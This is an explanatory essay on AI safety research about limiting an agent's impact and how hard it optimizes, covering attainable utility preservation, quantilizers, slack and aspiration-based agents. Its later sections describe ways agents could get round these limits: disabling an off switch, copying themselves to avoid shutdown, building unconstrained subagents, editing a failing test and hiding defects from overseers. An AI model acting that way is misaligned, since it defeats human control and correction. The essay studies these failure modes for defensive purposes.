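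With more searching, the system still found more of the verifier's mistakes. Khattar and colleagues counted the unsafe actions the system chose because the verifier had predicted they were safe. When the verifier misjudged object positions, the number rose from 95 with 5 samples to 161 with 75 samples, even though the system rejected every action the verifier predicted would be unsafe.

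## Can a limit on impact serve as a limit on optimization?

Some limits on impact indirectly restrain how hard an agent optimizes, by penalizing it for gaining the resources and skills that a harder search would need. They do little to restrain an agent that already has those resources and skills. Impact and optimization are also different quantities, since an agent can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

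### Penalizing gains in ability

The main argument that a limit on impact can also limit optimization is based on attainable utility preservation, which penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue other, auxiliary goals. Money, computing power and better planning help with almost any goal, so acquiring them changes the agent's scores on many auxiliary goals at once.

Suppose an agent whose task is to paint a car pink also has ten auxiliary goals, and could expect a reward of 0.5 on each if it did nothing. Learning to use a spray gun raises one of these rewards to 0.6. That is a change of 0.1 out of a total of 5, so with a penalty weight of 1 the penalty is 0.02. Doubling the agent's computing power raises all ten to 0.6, for a penalty of 0.2. Learning to use the spray gun is worth the penalty if it makes a pink car 5 percentage points more likely, but doubling the computing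 power would have to raise that probability by more than 20 points.

Turner (2018) first proposed the method in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and expected an agent using it to make only the small, task-specific improvements to itself that its goal required. An agent that accounted for the energy used by its own thinking might even switch to a milder way of choosing plans, because trying as hard as possible would itself have an impact. Turner called this idea highly speculative and didn't know whether the switch would be safe. Turner had at first suspected that low impact and mild optimization were the same problem, but no longer thought so when the post appeared.

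The post includes a theorem that an agent can't change its ability to reach its own goal without also changing its ability to reach some other goal. This seems to imply that the agent is penalized whenever it gets better at something, but the theorem doesn't show that the penalty is larger for self-improvement than for painting. A simpler proof, offered by a commenter who found the original unclear, shows why. Take the goal of having performed a particular action, which scores 1 if the agent performs it and 0 otherwise. Performing the action changes the agent's ability to reach that goal. This works for every action except doing nothing, including picking up a brush.

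The experiments in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), used grid worlds and Game of Life environments, where the agents had no way to buy computing power or rewrite their own code. The results therefore can't show whether the penalty would have stopped them from doing so.

### Loosening the limit until the agent is useful

Turner also proposed a procedure for setting the limit. The designers pick a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and treat its penalty as one unit of impact. They then give the agent a budget of N units and score each plan by

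task score − total penalty / (N × one unit).

The task score is at most 1, so any plan that uses more than N units scores below zero. The agent prefers doing nothing to such a plan, because doing nothing has no penalty and scores at least zero. The designers start with a very small N, raise it slowly and stop as soon as the agent does something useful.

This resembles mild optimization, in which an agent stops once its plan is good enough. Here the designers stop raising N once the agent is useful enough, so they never find out what it would do with a larger budget. Raising N lets the agent consider plans with more impact, but unlike a mild optimizer, it still picks the plan with the highest score at every setting.

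Turner and colleagues reported some support from their grid worlds. In the one with the crate, side effects appeared only when the penalty weight was small, and they suggested that designers could lower the weight until the agent became effective. Armstrong and Levinstein had worried that a single step might skip the useful range. Turner later argued that this can't happen if catastrophic plans receive, for example, at least ten times the penalty of the most impactful reasonable plan.

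Suppose a reasonable plan has a task score of 0.5 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan has a task score of 1 and an impact of 10. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once the penalty weight falls below 0.5, while the catastrophic plan does so only once the weight falls below 0.1. Designers who lower the weight by a tenth at a time will therefore see the reasonable plan well before the weight reaches the dangerous range. But the reasonable plan needs a high enough task score as well as a low impact. If it scores only 0.05 on the task, it doesn't beat doing nothing until the weight falls below 0.05, and by then the agent has already chosen the catastrophic plan.

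The procedure also fails if the first useful plan is dangerous. In one of Turner's examples, an agent wants to reach a square on the right, but people are about to shut it down. It can reach any square if it disables its off switch, and none if it is shut down. The penalty for disabling the switch is 1, and the reference action has a penalty of 0.5. With a budget of one unit, the scaled penalty is 2, which is more than the square is worth, so the agent accepts shutdown. The designers may see only that the agent does nothing and raise the budget to three. The scaled penalty is then about 0.67, and the agent gains by disabling the switch.

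People also have to be patient enough to follow the procedure. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* notes that starting with a timid agent and slowly making it bolder takes extra training time, and that competition encourages people to cut corners on such measures. Turner conceded that the scheme invites abuse by greedy people and knew of no reliable, automatic way to find the lowest impact level that was both useful and safe.

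### A benefit or too high a price?

Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability papers, questioned the penalty on gains in a comment on Turner's post. She agreed that it counteracts the incentive to resist shutdown, but thought it could "cripple" the agent by encouraging it to settle for worse solutions than safety requires. In the grid world with the off switch, the switch might be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should leave alone, or an obstacle, which it should disable. A penalty on gains treats both cases alike. To tell them apart, the agent would need to know where the switch came from.

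Krakovna also objected to the aim, because people build advanced AI to have a large beneficial impact. Before giving up that impact, Krakovna wanted to try preventing side effects and to look for other ways to make an agent accept shutdown.

Turner was pleased that the agent wouldn't go far to improve itself. Turner wanted to use it as a safe technical oracle that would help researchers solve particular alignment problems and then build a more robust system. Turner didn't expect low impact to be enough in the long run, because sooner or later someone would set the impact limit too high. But without a penalty on gains, the agent could become a vastly powerful optimizer, and the rest of the impact measure would have to be almost exactly right.

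Turner and Krakovna were partly talking about different systems. Weaker solutions are acceptable from an oracle that people use for a few years, but they may defeat the purpose of a system meant to cure diseases or run factories. Turner's last argument applies in either case, since a flawed measure does less harm if the agent is less able to exploit it. In complaining about worse solutions, Krakovna is also, in effect, describing mild optimization. If the penalty does make the agent settle for worse solutions, it limits optimization, but nobody has chosen how much worse those solutions should be.

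Another critic on the same page doubted that the agent could do anything useful. Every action except the reference action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, and the penalty might then rule out all of those actions. The critic noted that a rule giving every action a prohibitive penalty would meet nearly all of Turner's requirements for an impact measure. Such a rule would prevent all optimization, because the agent would never do anything.

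Turner and Krakovna also disagreed about whether an impact measure needs information about human values. Turner hoped that a penalty on ability would not. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both independent of values and useful in the way people want. If Krakovna is right, designers have to decide which abilities matter, and the agent can increase, without penalty, any ability they leave out.

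### Searching hard within the limit

The penalty applies to what the agent's actions change, not to the number of plans it compares before acting. A chess program moves one piece per turn whether it looks two moves ahead or thirty. Likewise, an agent with an impact budget can examine every permitted way of painting the car and choose the one most likely to succeed.

Attainable utility preservation doesn't change this for abilities the agent already has. It compares each action with doing nothing, and an agent that does nothing keeps its abilities. Turner imagined an agent that already had a solar system's worth of computing hardware. Its impact budget would stay about the same, but it might make several times as many paperclips because it would use the budget more efficiently. The agent would stay within the limit on impact while optimizing much harder than a weaker agent with the same budget.

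If the penalty counts the electricity used for thinking, the agent has a reason to stop at some point. But it will keep thinking as long as another hour of search reduces its impact elsewhere by more than the electricity adds. That can be a long time, especially if the search finds a loophole in the measure.

### Are impact and optimization one quantity?

Some definitions of optimization look only at results, which makes it sound much like impact. Yudkowsky (2008) gave the best-known one in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, find the share that are at least as good as the one it reached, and count how many times a whole has to be halved to get down to that share:

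optimization in bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good).

For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains that the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good. If the outcomes aren't equally likely, that share is replaced by the probability of doing at least this well by default. Yudkowsky also applied the idea to plans, which connects it to quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a plan worth at least 3.3 bits, and about 4.8 on average, regardless of how much the plan changes the world.

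Opening a six-digit combination lock on the first try takes about 20 bits of optimization, since only one of a million combinations works. But it changes almost nothing except the positions of a few dials and a bolt. Dropping a match in a dry forest can change far more with much less optimization. If half of all dropped matches start a fire, an agent that wants a fire and gets one has achieved 1 bit of optimization and may have burned down the whole forest. If the agent didn't want the fire, the fire is purely a side effect and adds no bits.

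A limit of 10 bits would therefore forbid opening the lock and allow the fire. A limit on physical change would do the opposite.

Bits don't measure effort either. Someone who reads the combination off a note opens the lock at once, while someone who tries one combination per second may need more than 11 days. Either way, the open lock counts as 20 bits of optimization compared with a single random guess. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization. When Taylor and colleagues ask in their agenda for a system that doesn't try too hard, they are asking about effort, which this measure leaves out.

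Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at robustness instead of improbability. An optimizing system is one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of targets, even if something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders is part of such a system, because they would replace a few walls that someone removed overnight. A ball in a valley is too, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.

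The robot can also make the system a stronger optimizer without having any impact. If nobody puts up a barrier, the ball rolls down by itself and the robot never has to touch it, so its impact is zero compared with a world in which it does nothing.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). If it always does so, it scores 0.69 nats (1 bit).

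They prove that a system's score is zero for any goal it can't affect. An agent with no influence on the world therefore can't optimize it, so banning all effects would also ban optimization. But once an agent has some effect, the score doesn't depend on the effect's size. Multiplying everything at stake by a million leaves the score the same, so an agent that always chooses correctly between two buttons scores 1 bit whether the buttons control a lamp or a dam.

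A proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, described by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) in *Optimisation Measures*, comes closest to joining impact and optimization. It starts with "disturbance", a measure of how much an action affects the world regardless of anyone's goals. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the KL divergence between the default probabilities of outcomes and the probabilities after the action. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that could have produced a result at least as good, and any disturbance beyond that is wasted.

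Suppose two lamps are each on half the time, independently, and the agent cares only about the first. Raising the chance that the first lamp is on to 90% takes a disturbance of 0.74 bits. If the agent does the same to the second lamp, the total is 1.47 bits, but the optimization is still 0.74. Changing the second lamp is a side effect in the ordinary sense, so here

disturbance = optimization + wasted motion.

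On these definitions, a cap on disturbance also caps optimization, because optimization is part of disturbance. But an agent that optimizes very little can still cause any amount of disturbance that doesn't serve its goal, so a cap on optimization doesn't limit disturbance. A cap on disturbance also doesn't determine which part the agent gives up, so a maximizer will cut the wasted part first and use all the disturbance it is still allowed for its goal.

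This is the strongest argument for treating an impact limit as an optimization limit, but it depends on measuring impact by changes in probability. By that measure, a lamp and a forest fire count the same if their probabilities change by the same amount. Garrabrant's bits also differ from Yudkowsky's. Raising the chance that the lock opens from one in a million to 99% counts as 6.6 bits by Garrabrant's measure and almost 20 by Yudkowsky's. If the lock is certain to open, Garrabrant's measure becomes infinite.

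MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also found that the only measure of optimization that meets six reasonable requirements is the expected score, shifted and rescaled. Two of these requirements are that the measure is zero when the expected score stays the same and that it can be averaged over outcomes. Garrabrant's proposal drops the averaging requirement. A designer who wants to limit "optimization" must therefore still choose which quantity to limit, and the choice changes which plans are allowed.

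### Which impact limits restrain optimization?

A penalty on differences in the state of the world rules out some plans but hardly restrains optimization, because planning itself and many gains in power change very little physically. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2019) makes a similar point about people. Losing your keys or being locked in a room matters a great deal to you, though the world is physically almost the same. Similarly, if the six-digit lock guards the passwords to a data centre, opening it barely changes the state of the world but greatly increases what the agent can do.

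A penalty on gains in ability would catch that if the auxiliary goals reflect the gain, but relative reachability would not, because it counts only losses.

In 2020 Turner proposed a version that penalizes an agent for becoming better able to reach its own goal. The penalty is

λ × (gain in future ability) / (loss from waiting one step),

and it is zero if the action brings no gain. Suppose the agent could expect a future reward of 0.90 after waiting and 0.92 after its best action. The best action then has the full penalty of λ, and one that leads to 0.91 has half of it. The differences are tiny, but the penalty depends on how close the agent comes to the best step available, so it comes near to penalizing optimization itself.

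In the grid world with the off switch, this version resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less. The original penalty, without planning ahead, allowed resistance at any weight up to 1. Turner left open whether the new version would produce mild behaviour in richer environments. One critic expected it either to do nothing or simply to optimize its reward, depending on λ. The numbers above support this prediction. Going halfway to the best step brings half the gain and half the penalty, so the agent does best to wait if λ is above 0.02 and to take the best step if λ is below 0.02. The penalty also ignores immediate reward, so it is safe only if maximizing reward in the next step is safe.

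| What the limit penalizes | Effect on optimization |
|---|---|
| Differences in the state of the world | Almost none, unless the measure counts the agent's own computing |
| Lost abilities only | Almost none, and self-improvement is free |
| Gains and losses in ability | Makes new resources and general self-improvement costly, but leaves existing abilities unrestricted |
| Gains in ability to reach the agent's own goal | Penalizes steps close to the best one, but may lead to all or nothing |
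| Computing power or energy used for planning | Limits the search directly |

The limit in the last row is the most direct. Turner asked whether designers could make progress on mild optimization by increasing the measured impact of activities related to optimizing. The measure would then penalize computing much more than its physical effects justify, so the designers would be adding a separate limit on effort to the impact measure. They would still need the rest of the measure to penalize actions that take hardly any planning, such as dropping the match in the forest.

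## Are the two limits enough when used together?

Using both limits prevents more failures than using either alone, and researchers have designed several agents that combine them. An agent with both limits can still fail if it hands its work to another agent that has neither, and the limits don't correct a badly chosen task.

### Accepting a worse result to do less damage

An agent that has to do its task as well as possible may have only a few plans to choose from, all of them damaging. If its designers accept a slightly worse result, more plans qualify and the agent can pick the least harmful. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) designed an agent around this idea in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, and they call the loss the designers accept *slack*. Slack is measured against the best possible result. In an example from *Thresholded Lexicographic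 Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a traveller agrees to a trip that takes at most 20% longer than the fastest one.

The agent has two objectives in strict order. It first works out the best result it could expect on the task. Then, among the plans that come within the slack of that result, it picks the one with the lowest expected penalty for side effects.

In one test task, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can. Each push over a delicate surface adds 10 penalty points, and each push over a less delicate one adds 5. Suppose the room has three routes.

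| Route | Moves | Side-effect penalty | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Over the doormat | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Around both | 15 | 0 | 5 |

The robot dirties the rug with no slack, crosses the doormat with a slack of 2, and does no damage with a slack of 5. Saisubramanian's slides for the SafeAI 2021 workshop also use a best cost of 10 and a slack of 5.

The designers can calculate how much slack the robot needs. They solve the task once with every action available and once without the actions that cause side effects. The difference between the two results, here 15 − 10 = 5, is the smallest slack that avoids all damage. If the task has no solution without those actions, some damage is unavoidable and people have to choose the slack.

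An ordinary impact penalty has no such limit on what the agent may sacrifice. If the clean route took 100 moves and the penalty weight were 10, the doormat route's moves plus penalty would total 12 + 10 × 10 = 112, so the robot would take the 100-move route to avoid a little dirt. With a slack of 5, it would cross the doormat.

The formal method checks each step instead of whole routes. The robot may take an action only if its expected result is within (1 − γ) × δ of the best action's, where δ is the slack and γ is the discount factor. Even if the robot loses that much at every step forever, the discounted losses add up to only δ. But the rule is stricter than necessary. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 5, a step may lose only 0.25, which rules out a sidestep that adds two moves to a ten-move trip. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* mentions earlier work that ignored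 the slack bounds, which gave up the guarantee but could still be useful in practice.

The robot doesn't know at first that rugs matter. It collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalties and then plans again. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), a longer paper by the same researchers, compared kinds of feedback on the box task and on a driving task in which a fast car splashes pedestrians. Corrections from a person watching the robot needed the fewest samples. Strict approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 samples. Demonstrations were less reliable, partly because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited.

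A slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost was usually enough to avoid all side effects. An ordinary impact penalty did poorly with a learned model of the damage, though with a perfect model it sometimes did about as well as an ideal agent. This comparison is weak evidence for slack, because Saisubramanian and colleagues had to adapt the penalty to a setting it wasn't designed for.

This agent is mild about its task, but it will use all its slack for even a tiny reduction in the side-effect penalty. If the learned penalty contains an error, the agent can use the slack to exploit it, just as a maximizer can exploit any flawed impact measure. One remedy would be to allow slack on the penalty too. If the robot accepted any penalty within 10 points of the lowest and then preferred the fastest route, it would cross the doormat in 12 moves instead of going around it in 15.

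### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a target range, called an *aspiration*, instead of something to maximize. The agent has to keep the expected total of some quantity inside that range. The range can cover several quantities at once, as when the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. An introduction to this line of work, *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, starts with the simplest case, a single target value.

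The hard part is staying on target over many uncertain steps. For each situation and each action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it could still expect. It uses these ranges to turn its target for the current situation into a target for its next action, and then into a target for whatever situation follows.

Suppose an agent has to paint between 4 and 6 metres of fence on average. With a brush it can expect to paint anything from 0 to 5 metres, and with a sprayer anything from 5 to 12. A maximizer would take the sprayer and paint 12. This agent can meet its target with either tool, and it prefers the brush, which splashes less.

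The target of 4–6 doesn't fit within the brush's limits, so the agent lowers it to 3–5. To compensate, it raises the sprayer's target to 5–7. If it then uses each tool half the time, the two targets average 4–6 again.

The agent can use the brush more often if it narrows the target first. At half the width, the target for the brush becomes 4–5, which already lies within 4–6, so the agent never needs the sprayer. The algorithm maximizes the probability of the freely chosen action. Narrowing the target increases the agent's freedom now but reduces it later.

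Suppose the weather is decided next, and the brush can cover 0–8 metres if the day is dry and 0–2 if it rains, with equal probability. The middle of the brush's target, 4.5 metres, is 90% of the way up its range of 0–5. The agent therefore aims for 90% of the maximum in each case, which is 7.2 metres if dry and 1.8 if wet. It centres a copy of the target on each figure and shrinks the second copy to fit under 2 metres. The new targets are 6.7–7.7 and 1.6–2.0, which average 4.15–4.85, within the brush's target of 4–5. Each new set of targets averages to a range inside the previous target, so the expected total at the end is inside the original one.

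The guarantee covers only the average. An agent that paints 500 metres of fence 1% of the time and nothing the rest of the time also averages 5 metres. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent should prefer actions whose results vary less.

They also suggest several safety criteria for choosing among acceptable actions. One is closeness to a default policy, such as what people usually do. Another is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. An agent that could bring about any of ten definite futures scores the natural log of 10, or about 2.3, and one that could bring about any of 1,000 scores about 6.9. An agent guided by this measure would tend to avoid gaining control of systems that it could badly disrupt.

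Dima and colleagues recommend that the agent choose among plans at random, favouring those with lower scores, rather than fully minimize any of these criteria. This limits how hard it works to reduce side effects, as well as how hard it pursues its task. With the two earlier plans for painting a car, a maximizer always misled the neighbours to lower its impact by 0.001. An agent that picks plans in proportion to exp(−100 × impact) would mislead them about 52% of the time, which is better but still far too often.

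Nobody has shown that aspiration-based agents cause fewer side effects. The paper's experiments measured the amount of computation required by part of the algorithm. The algorithm also requires a correct model of a finite world in which the agent can never return to an earlier situation.

### Harm that no reward can outweigh

With slack, the task comes first, so the agent will do some damage if every plan within the slack does. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore apply it only to side effects that people could tolerate. For serious harm, designers could put safety first and let the agent pursue its task using only the actions still allowed.

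*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) shows when an agent needs a veto that removes harmful actions before it compares rewards. A fixed penalty for harm is enough if the task reward has a limit and the penalty is large enough to outweigh it. A penalty of 10 always outweighs a task worth at most 1, but may not outweigh one worth up to 20. A veto works however large the rewards become. Without one, designers need to cap the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein's design does.

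Balogh's example also shows why the agent has to look ahead. A person asks for water, but the water is poisoned, and the agent has two steps to serve the person water. If the agent spends a step on its own task, it hurts nobody immediately but no longer has time to replace the water and serve it. A rule that considers only immediate harm allows this, but Balogh's rule allows only replacing the water. Agents using Balogh's rule caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, although the worlds were tiny and the rule relied on a definition of harm Balogh supplied. The slack method would miss harm caused by such delays because it counts only side effects that appear immediately.

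### Why a mild agent might build a maximizer

Neither limit helps much if the agent creates something that lacks it. For example, a satisficer might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car. It could paint a car itself, which has a 96% chance of working, or write a program that maximizes the probability of a pink car, which has a 99.999999% chance. Both plans meet the threshold, so the satisficer could choose the second.

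Stuart Armstrong gave an early version of this worry in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). The word "want" is too strong for the car example, since the satisficer is indifferent between the two plans. But it still has to pick one, and if it picks the plan that takes the least work, it may build a maximizer. Arbital compares this to a very capable person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the job.

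In Arbital's terms, satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of its own way of choosing, but it also approves of others, so it could switch to one that optimizes harder. This can happen without building a new agent. At many points in a program, choosing the highest-ranked option is just as easy as choosing a random good one, and each choice of the highest-ranked option adds some optimization.

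A quantilizer should be less likely to build a maximizer, because it can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If one human plan in a million involves building a powerful optimizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan. Arbital describes this as the most important idea in quantilization, but quantilizers themselves as not quite what designers need.

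The protection depends on how rarely people delegate. On a software team where 20% of plans begin by launching an autonomous agent, those plans may well score highest, and a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would then delegate every time. To restore the protection, designers would have to remove such plans from the base distribution or check the limits on every agent that people usually launch.

Arbital proposes that anything an agent builds should count towards its own limit. It could then be acceptable for the agent to build a second, equally mild agent, but not a maximizer, however little effort that took. Deciding what counts is difficult because even a thermostat is a small optimizer that forces a room to a particular temperature, and an agent that could never install one would be of little use.

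### A subagent that avoids the impact penalty

An agent can also get around an impact penalty by building a *subagent*, another agent or program that works for it. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how this defeats attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals.

In Armstrong's grid world, a robot earns its reward when it or a subagent reaches a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and the robot receives a penalty if its ability to reach that button changes. The robot can assemble a subagent from three nearby pieces.

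Suppose first that the penalty uses the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for one step. The robot programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then act freely. During construction, the robot can still reach the red button fastest by walking there itself, so its ability to reach the button doesn't change and there is no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the robot does nothing forever. The penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

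Comparing the world with one in which the robot never acted restores some control, but not much. Suppose the red button is ten moves away and each move multiplies the value of reaching it by 0.9, so the robot's ability to reach it is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the shortest path to the blue button passes one move from the red one, walking it raises the robot's ability to 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.55. But if the subagent walks that path while the robot stays still, the robot's ability remains 0.35 and the penalty is zero.

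This works only if the robot gives up control of the subagent. If it could order the subagent to press the red button, the subagent's position would count towards the robot's own ability. The penalty therefore encourages the robot to build a subagent it can't command, which is worse than building one it can command.

The penalty still restricts the subagent. If the subagent headed for the red button, the robot could reach the auxiliary goal just by waiting, and the penalty would rise. So the subagent may gain the power to press the button as long as it doesn't use that power. The remaining restriction is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's older penalty, which limits how much a list of quantities changes, not how much the agent is able to change them.

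Subagents are less able to undermine penalties on lost abilities. If the robot has to give its legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button itself, and it incurs a penalty unless the subagent obeys its orders. According to Armstrong, subagents therefore undermine attainable utility preservation much more than they undermine relative reachability, which counts only losses.

Designers can't fix this just by extending the measure to cover subagents. The robot could send a boulder rolling towards the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. The robot may not even need a second object. If it locks its own wheels so that it can't turn towards the red button, it can drive past without gaining any ability. The loophole exists whenever a penalty depends on what the agent could do in future and the agent can restrict its own future actions.

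It is uncertain how often a real agent could exploit this. Armstrong's proof covers simple cases, and an agent with hundreds of auxiliary goals would have to satisfy many constraints at once. Armstrong expects a capable agent to manage it, partly because the subagent only has to lower the penalty, not remove it.

Combining the limits would help in some of these cases. A mild optimizer might never search far enough to find a carefully programmed subagent, and an impact measure that tracks the state of the world would register a maximizer that consumed a city's electricity. But the same subagent can escape both limits, so their failures aren't independent. Suppose each limit fails 10% of the time, and subagents that escape both account for 2 of those 10 percentage points. If the other failures are independent, both limits fail in about 2.7% of cases, compared with 1% if all failures were independent.

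### Two agents that back each other up

Two low-impact agents can also have a large effect together while each measures its own impact as zero. Suppose they paint a town's 1,000 cars together, and each would do all the work if the other stopped. Each agent compares its plan with what would happen if it did nothing. In that case the other agent would paint all 1,000 cars, so each counts its own impact as zero.

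An agent might even create this situation. During one task it could build a backup copy of itself, which adds little impact if the two carry out the same steps the agent would have taken alone. On the next task, both can ignore their impact.

One fix is for each agent to assume that the other is switched off. Each painter would then count all 1,000 cars. But the same assumption lets Armstrong and Levinstein's two AIs deflect an asteroid while each measures almost no impact.

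Comparing the world with one where both agents are off gives the right answer in both cases. To make that comparison, designers have to know which agents belong together. That may be easy for two robots from the same factory, but when one agent has secretly built the other, it is as hard as recognizing a subagent.

### Averting instrumental incentives

In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues listed the pressures behind this behaviour as a third problem, called *averting instrumental incentives*. Almost any goal gives a capable agent incentives to preserve itself, keep its goal unchanged, and acquire resources and intelligence. An agent that wants a pink car doesn't value electricity or its own survival, but both make a pink car more likely.

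The two limits don't remove these incentives. An agent could copy itself to another server with a single command, which takes little effort, changes only a few files, and could protect the agent from shutdown. A mild, low-impact agent might therefore do this unless the impact measure specifically penalized becoming harder to switch off.

Simple rewards don't solve the problem either. If designers reward an agent for shutting down when people want it to, the agent gains by making them want to shut it down. Designers could instead keep the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it treats the people who know the goal with care. Taylor and colleagues object that the incentives return as soon as the agent becomes confident of a wrong answer. If it decided that people value only pleasure, it might gather resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

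Researchers had already proposed designs that removed particular incentives, such as the incentive to tamper with a shutdown button, but all of these designs had major shortcomings. The agenda's goal was a general method that would also cover outsourcing computation to the outside world.

Such a method would make mild optimization much easier. Designers could give an agent just enough computing power for good results. That limit isn't reliable at present, because a capable agent might rent more computers, rewrite its own code or build a stronger agent. An agent with no incentive to do these things would stay as weak as its designers made it. It could still choose an easy plan that floods the street, so the designers would also need to limit its impact.

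### Does the combination cost too much?

Both limits rule out some of the best plans, and the losses can add up. In the box example, avoiding all damage makes the trip 50% longer. The loss was much smaller in the experiments with slack, but people had designed those grids to have tolerable detours. In tests, requiring agents to ask for confirmation hindered coding agents only a little but office agents noticeably more.

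The two limits could prevent some tasks, not just delay them. Arbital points out that if good long-term outcomes are very unlikely by default, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them. Many impact measures would also count such outcomes, like curing a common disease, as very large impacts. A company might then remove the limits to compete with others. Taylor and colleagues warned that if safety methods can't keep up with more capable systems, a large gap will open between what people can do safely and what they can do efficiently.

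One reply is that people can adjust the limits to suit the task. Slack specifies how much performance the agent may give up to avoid side effects, and an aspiration can be ambitious where the task requires it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a stricter method that stops the agent if it can't avoid side effects, so slack is more useful when the damage is minor. The reply works well for routine jobs with many acceptable plans, but it is much weaker for tasks that only an extreme plan could accomplish, because loosening the limits until the agent succeeds also removes most of the protection.

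### Can anyone define impact without human values?

Krakovna doubts that a useful impact measure can be neutral about values. In the AXRP interview, she mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water. Whether spilling the water matters depends on what people want it for, not only on the physics of the spill.

Balogh proves more generally that if neither an agent's reward nor its inputs depend on what happens to other people, changing the labels for what counts as harm has no effect on what the agent learns. The result is nearly obvious, but it means that information about harm has to reach the agent through its reward or its inputs.

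*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats an impact penalty as a coarse approximation to the human preferences that designers left out of the task. On this view, a measure of impact can depend on values as long as it takes less work to specify than everything people care about. The experiments with slack support this for small cases, since a robot can learn to avoid rugs from a few hundred judgements without anyone specifying what makes a home pleasant.

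But the robot could learn this only because it could tell a rug from a bare floor. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from its inputs, it became worse at avoiding damage. Feedback also requires someone to notice the harm, which may be impossible if it is hidden or comes years later. The objection is therefore stronger against a universal formula for impact than against measures designed for particular settings, where people already know roughly what could go wrong.

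### Can the limits make up for a bad objective?

An agent with the wrong goal still pursues it under both limits, only less forcefully. If its job is to make a failing test pass, it can edit the test, and neither limit rules this out because the edit is easy and changes only one file. An aspiration doesn't solve the problem if it sets a sensible range for the wrong quantity.

Defenders of the limits can accept this, because the limits are meant to reduce the damage from a mistaken goal, not to choose the goal. If an agent has painted only one car the wrong colour, its owner can still correct the order.

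This reply assumes that people find out about the mistake and that the agent lets them fix it. Taylor and colleagues point out that an agent has a natural incentive to hide a defect in its objective, because it will do worse by its current objective if people change that objective. Hiding a defect can be as easy as leaving a line out of a report, and may change almost nothing else, so both limits could permit it. The reply therefore also depends on solving the third problem.
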